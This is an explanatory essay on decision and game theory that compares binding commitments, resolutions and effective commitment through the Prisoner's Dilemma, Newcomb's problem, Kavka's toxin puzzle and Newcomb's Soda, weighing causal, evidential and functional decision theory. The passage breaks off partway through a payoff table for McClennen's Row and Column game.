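# Committing in Advance and Deciding at the Moment: Whether an Agent Should Treat Them as the Same When Others Respond to It

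## The question and the games behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. Writers in both fields usually distinguish commitment from choice. A commitment is anything an agent does in advance that settles, or is meant to settle, how it will act later. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind his army has committed to holding his ground. If he leaves the bridge standing, he still has to decide tomorrow whether to retreat, even if everyone is sure he won't.

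Suppose two players are each about to play a game in which they can cooperate or defect, and both are certain to cooperate. The first gave her move to a referee yesterday, and the referee will play it whatever she says now. The second will make a live choice today, with both options still open, and she will decide to cooperate. Should anyone treat these two players differently?

Either the player or her counterparty might ask this question. The counterparty is the other player, or a predictor, whose move depends on what it expects her to do. A player whose decision is still open can reason as she would have yesterday about which move to lock in, or she can treat today's decision as a new problem with its own right answer. The counterparty has to decide whether to cooperate with a player who locked in her move but refuse one who will merely choose it. An answer for one side need not carry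 over to the other. A counterparty may care only about the move and treat both players alike, yet the player with the open choice might still have earned more by defecting. Or it may reward only locked-in moves, which gives a player reason to lock hers in even if she sees no merit in the distinction.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the argument turns on one small game. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, studied it in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. Each player picks cooperation or defection without seeing the other's pick. With the payoffs used from here on (the row player's first), the game looks like this:

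| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The basic puzzle depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game as one in which the lone defector does best, mutual cooperators next best, mutual defectors worse, and the lone cooperator worst of all. If the other player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better for her whatever he does, here by 1 in either case. She doesn't need to know anything about him to see this, not even whether he is rational. The same holds for him, so both defect and each gets 1 when each could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the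 only pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing moves alone. No joint arrangement would be better for both players than mutual cooperation, since even taking turns exploiting each other would give each an average of only 1.5.

Because defection dominates, an ordinary payoff-maximiser who faces a player certain to cooperate will defect and get 3, whether she locked in her move yesterday or will choose it today. The difference between committing in advance and choosing at the moment can therefore matter only to a counterparty who makes his own cooperation depend on hers.

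### Promises that do not pay to keep

Such a counterparty appears when the players move in turn. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but Ben moves first and Ann sees his move before making her own. Before the game starts, she promises to cooperate if he does.

Game theorists work out what will happen by starting at the end, a method they call backward induction. If Ben has cooperated, Ann gets 2 by keeping her promise and 3 by breaking it, so she breaks it. If he has defected, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects. Ben can work this out too. He will get 0 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so he defects, and they end with 1 each. Ann may have been sincere when she made the promise, but making it did not change the payoffs, and she would still do better by breaking it. Game theorists call a promise or threat credible only if the player will gain by carrying it out when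 the time comes.

Backward induction applies even to long games. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Both players should defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Cooperating in the ninety-ninth round then protects nothing either, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first round. The colleagues did not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented on a draft of the study and pointed to, among other things, the inability of human beings to reason backwards through a hundred moves. Backward induction thus describes players who maximise at every step and know this of each other, and it has been an unreliable forecast of what people do from the beginning.

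### Gaining by giving up options

Ann can avoid this outcome by giving up the ability to break her promise. If she can instruct a referee to copy whatever Ben does, Ben will get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. He will therefore cooperate, and Ann will get 2 instead of 1. The instruction has to be conditional, because if she bound herself to cooperate whatever Ben did, he would defect and get 3, and she would get nothing.

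The economist Thomas Schelling made this the centre of a theory of bargaining. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates this with a man to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher does him little good, because the seller knows he would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

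The bet helps the buyer only if the seller can see it and it stays binding. If the seller cannot see it, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing to collect. Even a certified contract may therefore be less final than it looks. A further danger arises when both sides can bind themselves. If buyer and seller bargain by letter, and each letter binds its author once signed, they may sign incompatible offers before either has read the other's, which would prevent a sale.

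All of this assumes that Ben can see Ann's payoffs and nothing else about her. He expects her to follow them, so she can change his forecast only by changing her payoffs or her options. Would she still need to change them if he could see how she decides?

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about that situation since 1969, mostly through a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. Nozick's (1969) *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* asks readers to imagine a being who has never, as far as they know, predicted their choices wrongly, and in whose predictions they have enormous confidence. In the version now standard, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already made her prediction and left. She put the million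 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, which is the dominance argument again. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000.

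Authors assume different levels of accuracy for the predictor. Nozick gives no percentage, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) uses 90 percent, and Yudkowsky and Soares use 99 percent in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The exact figure matters little when comparing average winnings, because with these sums one-boxers win more on average once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 percent. The two arguments therefore conflict even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

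Three decision theories recur in this report, and they are easiest to tell apart in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. A CDT agent can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the chance that it is full, so she takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Learning that she had taken only the opaque box would make it very probable that the million is there, so an EDT agent takes one box. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule to choose as though setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. An FDT agent reasons that if her procedure yields "one box" now, an accurate model of it yielded the same answer when the predictor consulted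 it, so she also takes one box.

Since EDT and FDT agree here, it takes another case to separate them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, use an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. In its standard form EDT leads an agent who would enjoy smoking to abstain, since lighting up would be bad news about her arteries. The FDT agent smokes, and so does the CDT agent. A lesion contains no model of anyone's decision, so for the FDT agent its presence does not depend on how her deliberation comes out. (Some refinements of EDT also permit smoking, though these then lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.)

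The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem have similar structures despite their different stories. In one version of the Dilemma, each player either cooperates, which gives the other a large sum *m*, or defects, which gives himself a small sum *t*. If both cooperate, each gets *m*. If both defect, each gets *t*. If only one defects, he gets *m* + *t* and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the first table above when *m* = 2 and *t* = 1, and Newcomb's payoffs when *m* = $1,000,000 and *t* = $1,000. The other player's move takes the place of the predictor's. If he is a psychological twin who tends to reason to the same conclusion, a player's cooperation is evidence that he cooperates too, although it does not cause him to. With the table's payoffs, if the two moves match with probability *p*, cooperation has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defection has 3 − 2*p*, so an EDT agent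 cooperates when *p* exceeds three quarters. A CDT agent defects even against a perfect twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hurley and Bermúdez among those who think the two puzzles differ in important ways.

In Newcomb's problem, too, a CDT agent treats committing in advance differently from deciding at the moment. If she can bind herself to take one box before the prediction is made, she does, because binding herself then causes the million to appear. If she is still unbound when the boxes are on the table, she takes both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of CDT can consistently hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time but irrational to one-box when the moment comes. They judge the act by the agent's circumstances at that moment, which include her poor preparation. Yudkowsky and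 Soares reply that an agent who can simply take one box doesn't need to bind herself earlier. According to *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, two-boxers typically think it is too late to get the million after the prediction, while one-boxers think it was within the agent's reach all along.

### Predictors and readers of source code

Newcomb's predictor, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe her, needs some representation of the agent from which to work out the agent's decision. It may be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. A near-perfect record is not essential. If the agent is a computer program, its source code is an unusually good representation, so a program that can read another program's code before choosing its own move is in much the same position as the predictor. In both cases, the counterparty's move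 depends on the procedure that will produce the agent's choice, but the choice itself, made later or in another room, has no causal effect on that move.

Suppose Ben has this kind of access to Ann. If her decision procedure keeps promises, he can find that out, expect a payoff of 2 from cooperating, and cooperate, so Ann doesn't need a referee. If her procedure uses backward induction, he can find that out too, and he defects. Schelling's buyer had to change his incentives because the seller could judge him by nothing else. Ann's open decision can serve the same purpose as the buyer's bet, provided that it is legible to Ben, meaning that he can detect and check it.

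The two-boxer's argument also applies to Ann, though. Once Ben has read her procedure and cooperated, his move is fixed, and she would get 3 by breaking her promise and 2 by keeping it. A causal decision theorist takes that as a reason to break it. A functional decision theorist answers that Ann is weighing this argument with the same procedure Ben read, and that if it were going to lead her to accept the argument, he would have seen that and defected.

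## Binding, resolution and predictable choice

Suppose Ben has cooperated and Ann is about to cooperate in return, which will give her 2 when she could have had 3. Calling her committed to this move could mean three things. She may have bound herself by leaving her move with the referee, so that she has nothing left to decide. She may have made a resolution yesterday to repay Ben, which she now has to keep with both options still open. Or she may have an effective commitment, which means only that she is going to cooperate, whether or not she thought about it before today. The move and the payoffs are the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in how things could still go wrong before Ann moves and in what Ben would have to look at to be sure she will cooperate.

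### Binding

Binding is a commitment that leaves no later decision, because the other options are gone or because the later self just carries out the plan. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, show how valuable it can be with a puzzle about an apple. Satan cuts the apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a finite time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden. In the version in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10.

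Eve believes that taking the first piece will not influence what she does later. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will lose the Garden anyway, and if she is going to take only finitely many, one more does no harm. She gains 1/2 either way, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she ends up with the whole apple and no Garden, at 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her at 0. Planning to take a million pieces and then stop doesn't help her, because she will have the same reason to take the next one. If she can bind herself to stop after a million, she gets almost all of the apple and stays in the Garden.

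Nothing tempts or confuses Eve at any point, and her values never change. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational agents should welcome the ability to bind themselves, and that an agent who lacks it may suffer as a result without having done anything irrational. They compare Eve to a series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he recommends taking piece 37. If he thinks the others are like him, his refusal would be a welcome sign that they are refusing too. An evidential decision theorist would count that in favour of refusing, but Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, do not.

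Meacham calls the general form of their defence the Binding Principle. It says that if a decision theory gives a bad result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. A causal decision theorist could use this to excuse her poor winnings in Newcomb's problem, since she would have bound herself to taking one box given the chance. Meacham rejects the principle because he thinks it fails for much the same reasons as an older principle about "mixed acts", in which an agent leaves her choice to chance.

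Binding also has to be very reliable to save Eve. If she has even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the rest, she is certain to take infinitely many of the infinitely many pieces. Ann's referee, who has only one move to play, can be much less reliable.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes the later self of someone who has bound herself as an automaton executing a plan. An agent who bound herself before the prediction will take one box when the time comes, but on his account she does not decide to take it, because by then she isn't deciding anything. Schwarz can therefore hold both that nobody rationally decides to one-box and that a rational agent may end up one-boxing.

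Meacham distinguishes an agent who has an extra option at the outset, which takes her straight to the outcome her plan would have reached, from one who has the willpower to go through with any plan she makes. Willpower does not help an agent who follows standard decision theory at every step, so it cannot replace a referee. She would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and carrying out one that disagrees would mean she had stopped following the theory.

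Schelling's house buyer also falls outside this definition of binding. After making his bet, he can still choose to pay $17,000, but the bet makes him worse off if he does. People ordinarily call both his bet and Ann's referee "precommitment", which is harmless for many purposes. The difference matters here because the buyer never has to act against his incentives at any moment.

### Sophisticated and resolute choosers

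A resolution does not change the options or the payoffs and relies on the agent to carry it out. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, complains that the standard theory of rational choice does not allow for this. Under that theory, people can treat a rule only as a maxim that informs their choices, not as a real constraint on them, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome. His earlier work contrasts sophisticated and resolute choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later point and picks the best of the plans she will actually follow. This is backward induction with her own later selves as the other players. A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best as a whole and then follows it because she adopted it.

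*Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (Andreou, 2022) describes someone who wants a comfortable retirement and must put aside small sums over many years to get it. On any given payday, she would rather leave the saving to her later selves. If they save, she can do without today's contribution, and if they don't, it would be wasted. So she never saves, although at every age she would prefer always saving to never saving. Andreou treats this as a Prisoner's Dilemma among one person's selves at different times.

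A sophisticated saver foresees this and might pay a fee to a fund that takes the money out of her salary before she sees it. A resolute saver puts the money aside each payday without paying a fee. Ann's case works the same way. If the referee charges half a unit, a sophisticated Ann hires him and ends with 1.5, rather than the 1 she would get without him. She would pay any fee below 1. A resolute Ann gets the full 2, provided that Ben can tell she is resolute.

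Commitment devices may have worse problems than the fee. Andreou points out that a suitable device can be hard to find, and that a procrastinator may put off setting one up. If rational agents can be resolute, she suggests, then paying for a device is needlessly roundabout, since they could get the same result by sticking to their plans, and only the irresolute would need one.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper describes McClennen as holding that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve where resolute choice serves the person best. This is easy to accept for the saver, who will be old one day, but harder for Ann, who already has Ben's cooperation and is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 2.

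Andreou puts the general worry as a dilemma. Committing to an option seems redundant if the agent prefers that option anyway, and irrational if she doesn't. Andreou surveys two kinds of argument for resoluteness that try to escape the dilemma. One is that an agent can reasonably decline to reopen a question she has settled. The other is that we should evaluate the agent's way of deliberating, and a way of deliberating that serves her well may sometimes have her act against her present preference. Andreou herself thinks the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating is too simple. Acts and ways of deliberating get the same verdict if both are judged as wholes, or both moment by moment. They seem to conflict only when a whole plan is compared with a single moment of it. A causal decision theorist can accept that diagnosis and still insist on the momentary view, since a single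 moment is all Ann has left to decide about.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case in which an agent is paid for a resolution before the time to act on it. In a version with Ann as the agent, an eccentric billionaire shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she has every reason to trust will check whether she has that intention. She does not have to drink the toxin to be paid. If she passes the scan, the money will be in her account hours before the time for drinking, and she will be free to change her mind.

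Ann would happily be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. But she can see that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking will then do nothing except make her ill. Since she expects to leave the vial alone, she can't now intend to drink it. She also can't plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. Resolution is her only remaining option, because the billionaire's terms forbid hypnosis, deliberate forgetting and outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to shoot her, or signing a contract that gives everything she owns to her least favourite political party, if she doesn't drink.

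Kavka concludes that Ann cannot form the intention to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, not an order she could give herself at midnight. Ann has strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and she can no more intend something because it would pay than believe something because it would pay. If that is right, resolution cannot replace binding. An agent can resolve to do only what she expects to have reason to do, so she cannot form the resolution in just those cases where she needs it.

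Kavka's toxin puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, and the agent in it notices this. She looks for evidence that earlier winners were the ones who drank the toxin, but learns that she is the first to receive the offer. The billionaire pays her for intending to drink, whether or not she does. If he instead paid based on a reliable forecast that she would drink, this would be Newcomb's problem with a day's illness in place of the $1,000, and an FDT agent would drink.

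### Whether to drink

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) argues for keeping such resolutions, using a story adapted from Hume that has the same structure as Ann's game with Ben. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight. The farmer would gain from the neighbour's help even if he had to help in return, but once his own harvest is in, returning the help would only leave him worse off. He is about to retire to Florida, so his reputation is of no use to him, and he has no feelings about the neighbour either way. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if he gets a sincere assurance. If the farmer considers only the future consequences of each act, he knows that he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely say that he will, and he harvests alone.

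Gauthier compares whole courses of action, and only those that the farmer can choose. The most profitable course would be to give a sincere assurance, accept the help and then leave for Florida. That could happen, but the farmer cannot plan it, because giving a sincere assurance requires intending to honour it. Of the courses he can choose, the best is to give the assurance and keep it, and this is his reason for helping. An objector might say that the farmer should merely get himself to believe that he has such a reason, since the false belief is profitable. Gauthier thinks the belief is true, and that the objector wrongly assumes the rational act on each occasion must be the one that looks best on that occasion. He admits that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who acts on them will always have the best life she could, because she deliberates from a changing position in time.

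In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff quotes a test of Gauthier's. Roughly, an agent should keep a commitment if she expects her life to go better by keeping it than it would have gone had she made no commitment. In the toxin case, Ann's resolution to drink passes this test. If she drinks, she has a million dollars and a day's illness, and without the resolution she would have had neither. She should therefore drink, and since she can work this out at midnight, she can intend to. The test does not require an agent to carry out a failed threat if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

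Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, takes the opposite view in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999). According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman finds resolution too restrictive because the agent can't respond to a new ranking of her options. He also faults sophistication for failing to explain why people should sometimes stick to an intention that their present ranking opposes. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) make a similar complaint against strong resolution, comparing the agent to a machine locked into its plan. This is nearly Schwarz's description of someone who has bound herself, because an agent whose present judgement can never count against her resolution has nothing left to decide.

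Bratman proposes a no-regret condition, which the MIT OpenCourseWare notes state as follows: at the end of the plan, the agent should be glad if she stuck to her resolution and regret it if she did not. The saver meets this condition, since in old age she will be glad if she saved the money and sorry if she spent it. Ann does not meet it in the toxin case. If she drinks the toxin, she spends the evening ill, and she would have had the million anyway. If she doesn't drink it, she has nothing to regret. So she should not drink, and because she can see this at midnight, she can't intend to.

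Gauthier's test and Bratman's condition compare Ann's reply to Ben with different alternatives. Under Gauthier's test, she should cooperate because the 2 she gets by cooperating is more than the 1 she would have had if she had never been committed. Bratman's condition compares the 2 with the 3 she could have had at the end by not cooperating, and she will not regret taking the 3 unless she minds breaking her word. His condition therefore supports resolutions against temptation, but not cooperation once the other party has done his part. On both views Ann gains if Ben expects her to cooperate, but the views differ on whether that gain is still a reason for her to cooperate after she has it.

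Gauthier's view of the toxin puzzle is the minority one. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that Gauthier's solution fails. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, also thinks that ordinary agents cannot win the prize, and names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters.

### Effective commitment

Contracts, deposits and changes to one's own code are formal commitments, which are steps an agent takes that others can in principle identify. An agent is effectively committed to an action if it will in fact take that action, whether or not it did anything beforehand to ensure it. If the world is deterministic, every agent is effectively committed to every choice it will ever make, though it may not find out what it will choose until it has finished deliberating.

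The idea is easiest to accept for a computer program. Suppose Ann is a program whose code returns "cooperate" whenever Ben has cooperated. Her code settled what she would do from the moment it existed, even though she never ran a routine for making commitments. A routine that announced a commitment at ten o'clock would have been one more step in the same computation. On this view, the distinction between a decision an agent has already made and one it has yet to make is superficial, since Ben can learn either by reading the code.

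A natural objection is that people really do change when they commit themselves. Suppose a man is considering a frightening course of action. At ten o'clock he would back out if the occasion came, but at half past ten he resolves to act, and by eleven he would go through with it. A defender of the view can accept all of this. What the man would do at ten and what he would do at eleven are separate facts, and neither changes. His resolution partly explains the second. He can change his mind about what to do at eleven, but he can't change the fact of what he will do then, because any change of mind is part of the history that leads up to it. A person may well need a particular resolution in order to act, but to someone forecasting the act, the resolution matters only as part of the evidence.

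However, Ann can't decide whether to cooperate or defect by first checking which one she is effectively committed to, because she was effectively committed to whichever one she ends up choosing.

### Free and fixed at once

A sharper objection is that nobody can coherently model an act as both a choice and already fixed. Game theorists draw a choice as a point where a tree branches, with payoffs at the end of each path, and the choice is the agent's because she may take any branch. Newcomb's problem has four paths, one for each outcome in its payoff table. A perfect predictor rules out two of them, so a modeller who keeps all four no longer has a perfect predictor. But if he deletes the impossible two, the agent has only one branch left once the predictor has moved, and she isn't choosing. The objector concludes that free agents and predictable mechanisms belong to different idealisations.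 Asking what a rational agent should do against a perfect predictor mixes the two, and the answer will depend on which one the modeller gave up without saying so.

The reply is that deciding requires alternatives to compare, even if only one of them could really have happened. A chess program works out what would follow from each legal move, ranks the results and plays the best move. The position and the code determine which move that is, but the program still plays it because of the comparison. If it had ranked another move highest, it would have played that one. The ordinary tree leaves out the procedure that produces both an agent's act and the prediction of it, and a model can represent an agent like this by including that procedure.

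This shows that an agent can be predictable and still decide, but not which comparison she should make. CDT and FDT disagree about whether the comparison should hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, and the objector is right that a modeller who builds in either view has largely settled the answer.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, defends a similar reply for human beings. She imagines paying neuroscientists to ensure that she decides to take a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, although she is still confident that they will somehow change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks that she may as well go, and goes. Her certainty does not prevent her from deciding, and she still has to decide, because predicting the walk is not enough to get her off the couch.

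She traces the contrary intuition to a confusion between what is certain and what one cannot affect. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness whatever she does, so there is no point in deciding about it even though the outcome is uncertain. The walk is certain but still depends on the decision to take it. The future has to be open in the sense that it depends on the decision, and an agent can regard it as open in this way even when she is sure how she will decide. So Ann is not incoherent when she foresees her own cooperation and then chooses it. This does not settle Newcomb's problem, because the two sides disagree about whether the million depends on the decision.

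Hieronymi's argument is strongest when the agent foresees doing what she wants herself to do. Hieronymi contrasts this with Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. He has to plan around his own future decision as though someone else would make it, and Hieronymi regards this disunity as a familiar defect of agency. The sophisticated saver is in the same position. Whether Eve is too depends on whether each of her decisions was rational when she made it, as Arntzenius and colleagues claim.

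### Whether the act follows and whether others can tell

Before Ben relies on any commitment of Ann's, he needs to know whether it will lead her to cooperate, and he needs some way to tell whether she has it.

| | Does the act follow? | What must the counterparty check? |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Yes, as long as the device holds | The device, such as the referee's instructions |
| **Resolution** | Only if the agent keeps to it | Her intention, and whether she keeps her intentions |
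| **Effective commitment** | Yes, by definition | The procedure that will produce the act, or good evidence of how it works |

Either property can be present without the other. If Ann gives the referee her instructions in secret, her cooperation is assured, but Ben doesn't know that. In Kavka's case, the billionaire's scanner shows him exactly what Ann has resolved to do, but he still doesn't know whether she will drink the toxin in the afternoon.

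What makes a commitment effective depends on how well the other party can predict the agent. A perfect predictor can tell what Ann will do, and a good poker player can tell something from her face. A stranger can tell hardly anything, so he asks for a contract or a deposit. The predictor doesn't need a contract, and if Ann signs one, it matters to the predictor only because it may change what she will do.

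## When the time of deciding makes no difference

Suppose Ann is about to face a predictor, and she offers to pay for a contract that will hold her to her move. The offer is sensible only if deciding early will bring her something that deciding late would not. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) turns this into a test of how an agent decides. A problem is time-invariant if an agent who takes a given action gets the same outcome no matter when she decided on it.

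In a time-invariant problem, an agent who wants the outcome of some action can simply take that action when the time comes. If she would still pay to commit herself to it, she must expect that she would otherwise do something else. Sometimes this is because her tastes will have changed by then, as an addict's do, or because she will have learned something useful. But if her values stay the same and she learns nothing she didn't foresee, she is paying to stop herself from deciding in her usual way. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that something is wrong with her usual way. If the problem is not time-invariant, her payment may be sensible.

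Kavka's toxin puzzle is not time-invariant, because someone who decides before midnight to drink the toxin gets a million dollars, while someone who first decides the next afternoon gets just as ill and receives nothing. Eve's apple is time-invariant, because if she eats a million pieces and no more, she stays in the Garden whether or not she bound herself to stop there. By Yudkowsky's test, Eve's willingness to give something up to bind herself counts against her way of deciding, but Arntzenius and colleagues deny that it does.

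### Newcomb's problem

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a CDT agent who commits to taking only one box before the prediction raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to make that commitment. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself at this stage should do so.

But the predictor is as accurate about uncommitted agents as about committed ones. An agent who makes no arrangements in advance and takes only the opaque box can also expect $990,000, and she pays no fee. Newcomb's problem is therefore time-invariant, and the CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for a result that other agents get free.

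This depends on the predictor being equally accurate about both kinds of agent. Suppose she were right 99% of the time about bound agents and only 60% of the time about unbound ones. One-boxers would then average $990,000 if bound and $600,000 if not. Unbound two-boxers would average $401,000, so an unbound agent would still win more by taking one box. But even an agent who was always going to take one box could reasonably pay up to $390,000 to be bound, because the predictor would then be more likely to predict that choice correctly.

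Some early readers thought that timing mattered in another way. Nozick went through their letters for a magazine column, which Gardner published as *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Several wrote that if the prediction came after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to decide on one box so that the predictor could take this into account. If it came before, they would take both, because their thinking could no longer affect the prediction. In the first case, some also hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both boxes, but Nozick remarks that they underestimated the predictor.

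The readers who would take both boxes seem to have underrated the predictor too. If she is usually right about people who haven't yet heard of the problem, she must be able to foresee what they will conclude. Leslie (1991) imagines a chooser who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, he has found a note in the opaque box showing that the predictor knew what he would do. Putting off the decision makes no difference against such a predictor.

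### Newcomb's Soda

The CDT agent fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky argues that the EDT agent can also fail it, in a case called Newcomb's Soda.

Experimenters randomly give half the volunteers in a trial one soda and half another. The "chocolate soda" produces a subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the "vanilla soda" produces one for vanilla. After drinking her soda, each volunteer chooses one of the two ice creams to eat, and she can learn which desire she has only by noticing which one she picks. She will receive $1,000,000 if she drank the chocolate soda, whatever she eats, and $1,000 if she eats vanilla ice cream, whatever she drank. Among earlier volunteers, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

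An EDT agent who has drunk her soda treats her choice of ice cream as evidence of which soda it was. If she chooses chocolate, she is 90% likely to get the million, so the choice has an evidential value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. She picks chocolate because vanilla, which comes with $1,000 but only a 10% chance of the million, has a value of $101,000.

If she could commit the day before, though, her commitment would be no evidence about a soda that the experimenters had not yet assigned. She would have an even chance of the million whichever ice cream she committed to, and she would get the extra $1,000 by committing to vanilla.

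| | Value to an EDT agent before the soda | Value to her after the soda |
|---|---|---|
| **Chocolate ice cream** | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| **Vanilla ice cream** | $501,000 | $101,000 |

She would therefore pay up to $1,000 on the first day to stop herself from choosing chocolate on the second. Nothing that happens in between justifies the reversal, because she knew all along that she would drink one of the sodas and wouldn't be able to tell which. A CDT agent chooses vanilla on both days.

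Philosophers have long used similar cases against EDT, including the smoking lesion. In the Newcomb column, Nozick describes a man who may have inherited a fatal disease along with a scholarly temperament. The man would rather be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because that would be better news about his genes. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". Pruss (2025), in *An odd decision theory*, gives a version with a deadly gene and two flavours of ice cream, and *Egan and Agents* discusses one with migraines and chocolate. In all these cases, the hidden cause is already in place when the agent first considers what to do. Yudkowsky's volunteers drink the soda partway through the trial, so he can ask what an EDT agent would have wanted before any hidden cause existed.

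Newcomb's Soda is time-invariant if one compares volunteers who drank the same soda, but not if one compares averages across all volunteers. Among those who drank the same soda, everyone who eats vanilla gets the same amount, whenever she decided. Across all volunteers, those who committed to vanilla before drinking average $501,000, while those who decided on it afterward average $101,000. The averages differ because the soda influences who chooses vanilla later, so most of the later group drank the wrong soda.

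Not every evidential decision theorist accepts that choosing chocolate is a mistake. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a LessWrong essay, admits that the choice is counterintuitive but argues that evidential reasoning wins here as well as in Newcomb's problem. A reader disagreed in the comments. Suppose everyone who follows EDT picks chocolate. The experimenters assign the sodas at random, so half of these people will have drunk each soda, and their choice of ice cream isn't evidence of which one they drank. They will average $500,000, whereas people who always pick vanilla will average $501,000. The 90% figure from the earlier volunteers can't apply to a group whose members all choose the same ice cream.

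An EDT agent who sees this may stop applying the figure to herself and pick vanilla. According to a related argument, the tickle defence, sophisticated agents can examine their own beliefs and desires, after which their choice gives them no further evidence about its hidden causes. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the defence works if one understands rational deliberation properly, which would make EDT's advice match CDT's. Yudkowsky makes the soda's effect subconscious, so the agent cannot simply notice the desire, but this does not rule out the commenter's argument. Newcomb's Soda therefore counts against an EDT agent only if her own theory justifies treating her choice as the same kind of evidence as the earlier volunteers' choices.

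### Row and Column

In both problems so far, paying to commit suggests that the agent has a problem with her own later choice. Yudkowsky also discusses a game from McClennen in which paying to commit can be sensible. Row picks a row and Column picks a column, and Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
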